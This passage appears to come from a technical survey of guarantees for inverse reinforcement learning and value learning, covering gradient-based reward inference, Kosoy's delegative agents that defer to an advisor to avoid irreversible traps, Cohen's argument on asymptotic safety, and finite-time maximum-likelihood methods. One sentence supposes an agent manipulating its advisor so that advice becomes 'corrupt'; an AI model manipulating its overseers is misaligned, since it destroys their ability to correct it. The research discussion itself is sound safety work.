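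They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner adjusts its policy parameters in the direction that increases expected reward fastest. Suppose that raising one parameter by one unit raises only average speed, also by one unit, and that a second parameter does the same for average comfort. If the learning rate is 0.01 and an update raises the parameters by 0.03 and 0.01, the weights on speed and comfort must be 3 and 1. In general, the observer estimates how each parameter affects each feature and finds the weights by least squares. An expert at the optimum no longer adjusts its parameters, so the observer can't infer the weights this way.

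Jacq and colleagues had assumed that every new policy improves on the last. Ramponi and colleagues dropped that assumption because people sometimes get worse while learning. In simulations, they tested their method on learners that don't follow the gradient, such as Q-learners.

Their first theorem covers an observer who knows the policy parameters and learning rates but has to estimate the gradients from n drives per policy. After m learning steps, the error in the weights is, with high probability, at most of order

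(M/μ) × √(dq ln(2/δ)/n) × (√(ln(dq)/m) + √(dq)),

for d parameters and q features. M bounds the gradients, and μ is a lower limit on how much the estimated gradients vary across features. As m grows, the first term in the last bracket vanishes but the second remains. More learning steps therefore can't bring the bound to zero, whereas more drives per policy can.

The reason is a familiar bias in regression, in which noise in the explanatory variable pulls the fitted weight towards zero. Suppose one feature has a true gradient of 1, and the estimates of that gradient have a standard deviation of 0.5. Least squares then converges to 1/(1 + 0.25) = 80% of the true weight, however many steps the observer watches. With four times as many drives per policy, it converges to 94%. Ramponi and colleagues report that this bias did not noticeably affect the weights in their experiments.

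A second theorem covers an observer who sees only the drives and must also estimate the policies. It applies to a single learning step with a known learning rate and Gaussian policies, and the error falls as 1/√n. If the other quantities are bounded, these theorems give finite-sample guarantees up to constants. Assuming a specific update rule therefore leads to a guarantee for the reward, unlike assuming only that the learner has low regret, but the guarantee holds only if people really learn that way.

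### An advisor for risky actions

In the results so far, the observer only watches, so it can be wrong for a while without doing harm. An agent that acts may make a mistake it can't undo. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2017) lets an agent that knows neither the environment nor the reward hand any action over to an advisor that knows both. The environment can be very general, with situations that depend on the whole history, but it must come from a known list of hypotheses.

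Suppose an agent chooses between three actions in every round. One earns 1, one does nothing and earns 0, and one drives the agent off a cliff, after which every round earns 0. If nothing distinguishes the actions in advance, an agent without help has to risk the cliff to find out what each one does. An agent that can delegate can instead watch the choices of somebody who already knows.

Kosoy uses a discount factor of e^(−1/t), where t is the horizon, so roughly the first t rounds matter. The advisor may make mistakes, but the more of the total value an action loses, the less likely the advisor must be to take it. A parameter β sets how sharply this probability falls, and β has to grow faster than t^(2/3). At the borderline, where β = t^(2/3), a horizon of 1,000 rounds gives β = 100. The advisor then drives off the cliff with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, but chooses earning over idling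 only 52.5% of the time, because idling for one round loses only a thousandth of the total.

An agent that always delegated would get only about half the available value. Kosoy's agent delegates for on the order of t^(2/3) rounds, then repeats the action the advisor took most often. Over long horizons it gets nearly all the available value, much more than its advisor gets.

The exponent comes from balancing two losses. The agent acts alone whenever it has an action with an expected loss below a threshold of t^(−1/x)/β, so its total loss from acting alone is about t^(1−1/x)/β. It also delegates about t^(2/x) times, losing up to 1/β each time. The two losses are equal at x = 3, where each is t^(2/3)/β, which tends to 0 if β grows faster than t^(2/3). In the usual units, the regret over n rounds is of order n^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants. For an infinite list of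 hypotheses, the theorem shows only that the loss tends to 0 under each of them.

A fixed policy that drives off the cliff with probability p loses about pt over a horizon of t, so its regret is proportional to t. Kosoy avoids this by making both the advisor and the agent more careful as the horizon grows. The theorem's long-run guarantee therefore describes a different agent for each horizon, rather than one agent that gets safer with experience.

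The assumption about the advisor is very strong, as Kosoy acknowledges. An advisor who knows where every cliff is knows far more than a human supervisor does. Kosoy also considers an advisor who only has beliefs about the environment. If the agent is right to regard these beliefs as well calibrated, it ends up doing nearly as well as possible, judged by the advisor's beliefs, though it may still drive off a cliff that neither of them expected.

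The theorem also allows for "corrupt" states, in which the advice stops being reliable, for example because the agent has manipulated the advisor. But it requires that the advisor treat corruption as if the worst possible behaviour would follow, and that the agent be able to avoid corruption for long enough without giving up much value.

### An advisor who is merely sane

A much less competent advisor is enough if the agent can see the reward. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) requires only that the advisor never takes an action that loses long-term value and takes a nearly optimal action with at least some fixed probability. In the example with the cliff, the advisor could idle 99% of the time and earn 1% of the time. If the agent had to infer the reward from this advice, it would conclude that the advisor likes idling, but an agent that sees the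 reward only has to learn from the advisor which actions are safe and can find out for itself which of them earns reward.

The rate is slower, n^(3/4) instead of n^(2/3), which for a million rounds is about 31,600 instead of 10,000. The result also applies only to Markov decision processes with finitely many states. Because the agent observes the reward, this is no longer inverse reinforcement learning. A claim about inferred rewards that cites the weaker assumption about the advisor as support combines two different theorems.

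The proof discards all states that the agent can't reach from the start. In a comment, Michael Cohen objected that this might leave only a single state, and that the result seems to apply only to ergodic environments, in which the agent can always get back to where it was. The objection doesn't seem right, because the bottom of the cliff is reachable from the start and so stays in the model, even though the agent can't get back from it.

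The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2019) summarises a later version of this work. That version's regret bound allows traps and holds without dividing the task into episodes that start afresh. It still requires finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and algorithm parameters set in advance for a chosen horizon. A variant covers catastrophes that the advisor could not have prevented alone.

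### Safe in the end

*Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* (Cohen, 2019) argues that we can hope to prove a value-learning agent safe in the limit, but not safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. Even an agent that correctly learns what people value from its observations can learn almost any values, so some sequence of observations would convince it that everyone is better off dead. Cosmic rays have a tiny but positive probability of flipping exactly the bits in its memory that produce this sequence. In the long run, however, the share of flipped bits settles at a low level that a competent learner should be able to handle.

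Cohen considers the risk from cosmic rays acceptable and uses it to ask what designers should aim for. One commenter replied that a bound with an ε and a δ should be possible. This seems to be the right answer to the argument as it stands, which rules out only δ = 0. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster each day would have a risk of about 0.4% over ten years, a guarantee worth stating even though the agent would not be safe with probability 1.

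Conversely, a guarantee of safety in the limit can offer very little protection. An agent with a 50% chance of causing a disaster in its first year and no chance afterwards is asymptotically safe. Such a guarantee does not specify when errors happen, which matters when they are irreversible.

Kosoy replied that delegative reinforcement learning is not only safe asymptotically. For a given horizon it does bound the total loss, including the early rounds, but the bound is reassuring only if the horizon is long. Leaving out constants, the share of total value lost over a horizon of t rounds with a merely sane advisor is at most t^(−1/4). If falling into a trap loses half the total value, the chance of doing so is at most twice that share. Getting this limit down to 2% takes a horizon of 100 million rounds, and halving it again takes 16 times as many.

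The commenters also disagreed about how often real errors are irreversible. Kosoy suggested assuming that the advisor never strays so far from the best course that getting back would take too long. Another commenter objected that going back is usually impossible in the real world. Kosoy answered that most reasonable-looking actions have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption could hold approximately. Neither offered evidence, and the answer probably differs between recommending films and driving.

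### Finite time and finite samples

In some papers, "finite-time" or "non-asymptotic" guarantees concern the number of steps an algorithm takes to find the reward that best fits the data, not the number of demonstrations. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) defines the best fit as the reward whose entropy-regularised optimal policy gives the demonstrations the highest likelihood.

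Older methods solved a complete planning problem after every change to the reward. Zeng and colleagues alternate between one improvement of the policy and one small change to the reward, which takes much less computation. They prove that after K rounds the average squared gradient of the likelihood is of order 1/√K, so running a hundred times as many rounds reduces this bound by a factor of ten. A point where the gradient is zero may be only a local optimum, but if the reward is a weighted sum of features, it is the best fit overall.

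In that linear case, the gradient is the difference between the demonstrator's feature totals and those of the current policy. As K grows, the policy reproduces the recorded totals more closely, but the recordings may be unrepresentative. With the 1,199 drives from the earlier calculation, the recorded averages are within 0.05 of the true ones, with 95% confidence. If the algorithm comes within 0.01 of the recorded averages, the total error is at most 0.06. Coming within 0.001 lowers that bound only to 0.051, and no number of additional rounds can lower it below 0.05.

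Each round uses one expert trajectory. If each were a fresh, independent drive, K would also be the number of demonstrations, and the theorem would apply to the expert's true averages. In practice, an algorithm reuses the same recordings. Zeng and colleagues used a single expert trajectory in their experiments. On the simulated hopping robot, their method scored 3,122, compared with 3,593 for the expert and 20 for plain copying. The theorem doesn't explain this result, but it is impressive evidence that inferring a reward can work with very little data.

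The theorem also assumes that, under any policy, the influence of the starting state fades exponentially. This excludes environments where different early choices lead to places with no way back, such as the fork in the road. A planner can encounter those after any number of optimisation steps.

*Aligning Human and AI Systems* (Zeng, 2025) gives two separate guarantees for an algorithm that learns from fixed recordings. The first is about how quickly the algorithm converges, and the second is about how many recorded transitions are enough for an estimated model of the environment to approximate the real one. Only the second is about the amount of data, and it doesn't establish how many expert demonstrations are needed to recover the reward.
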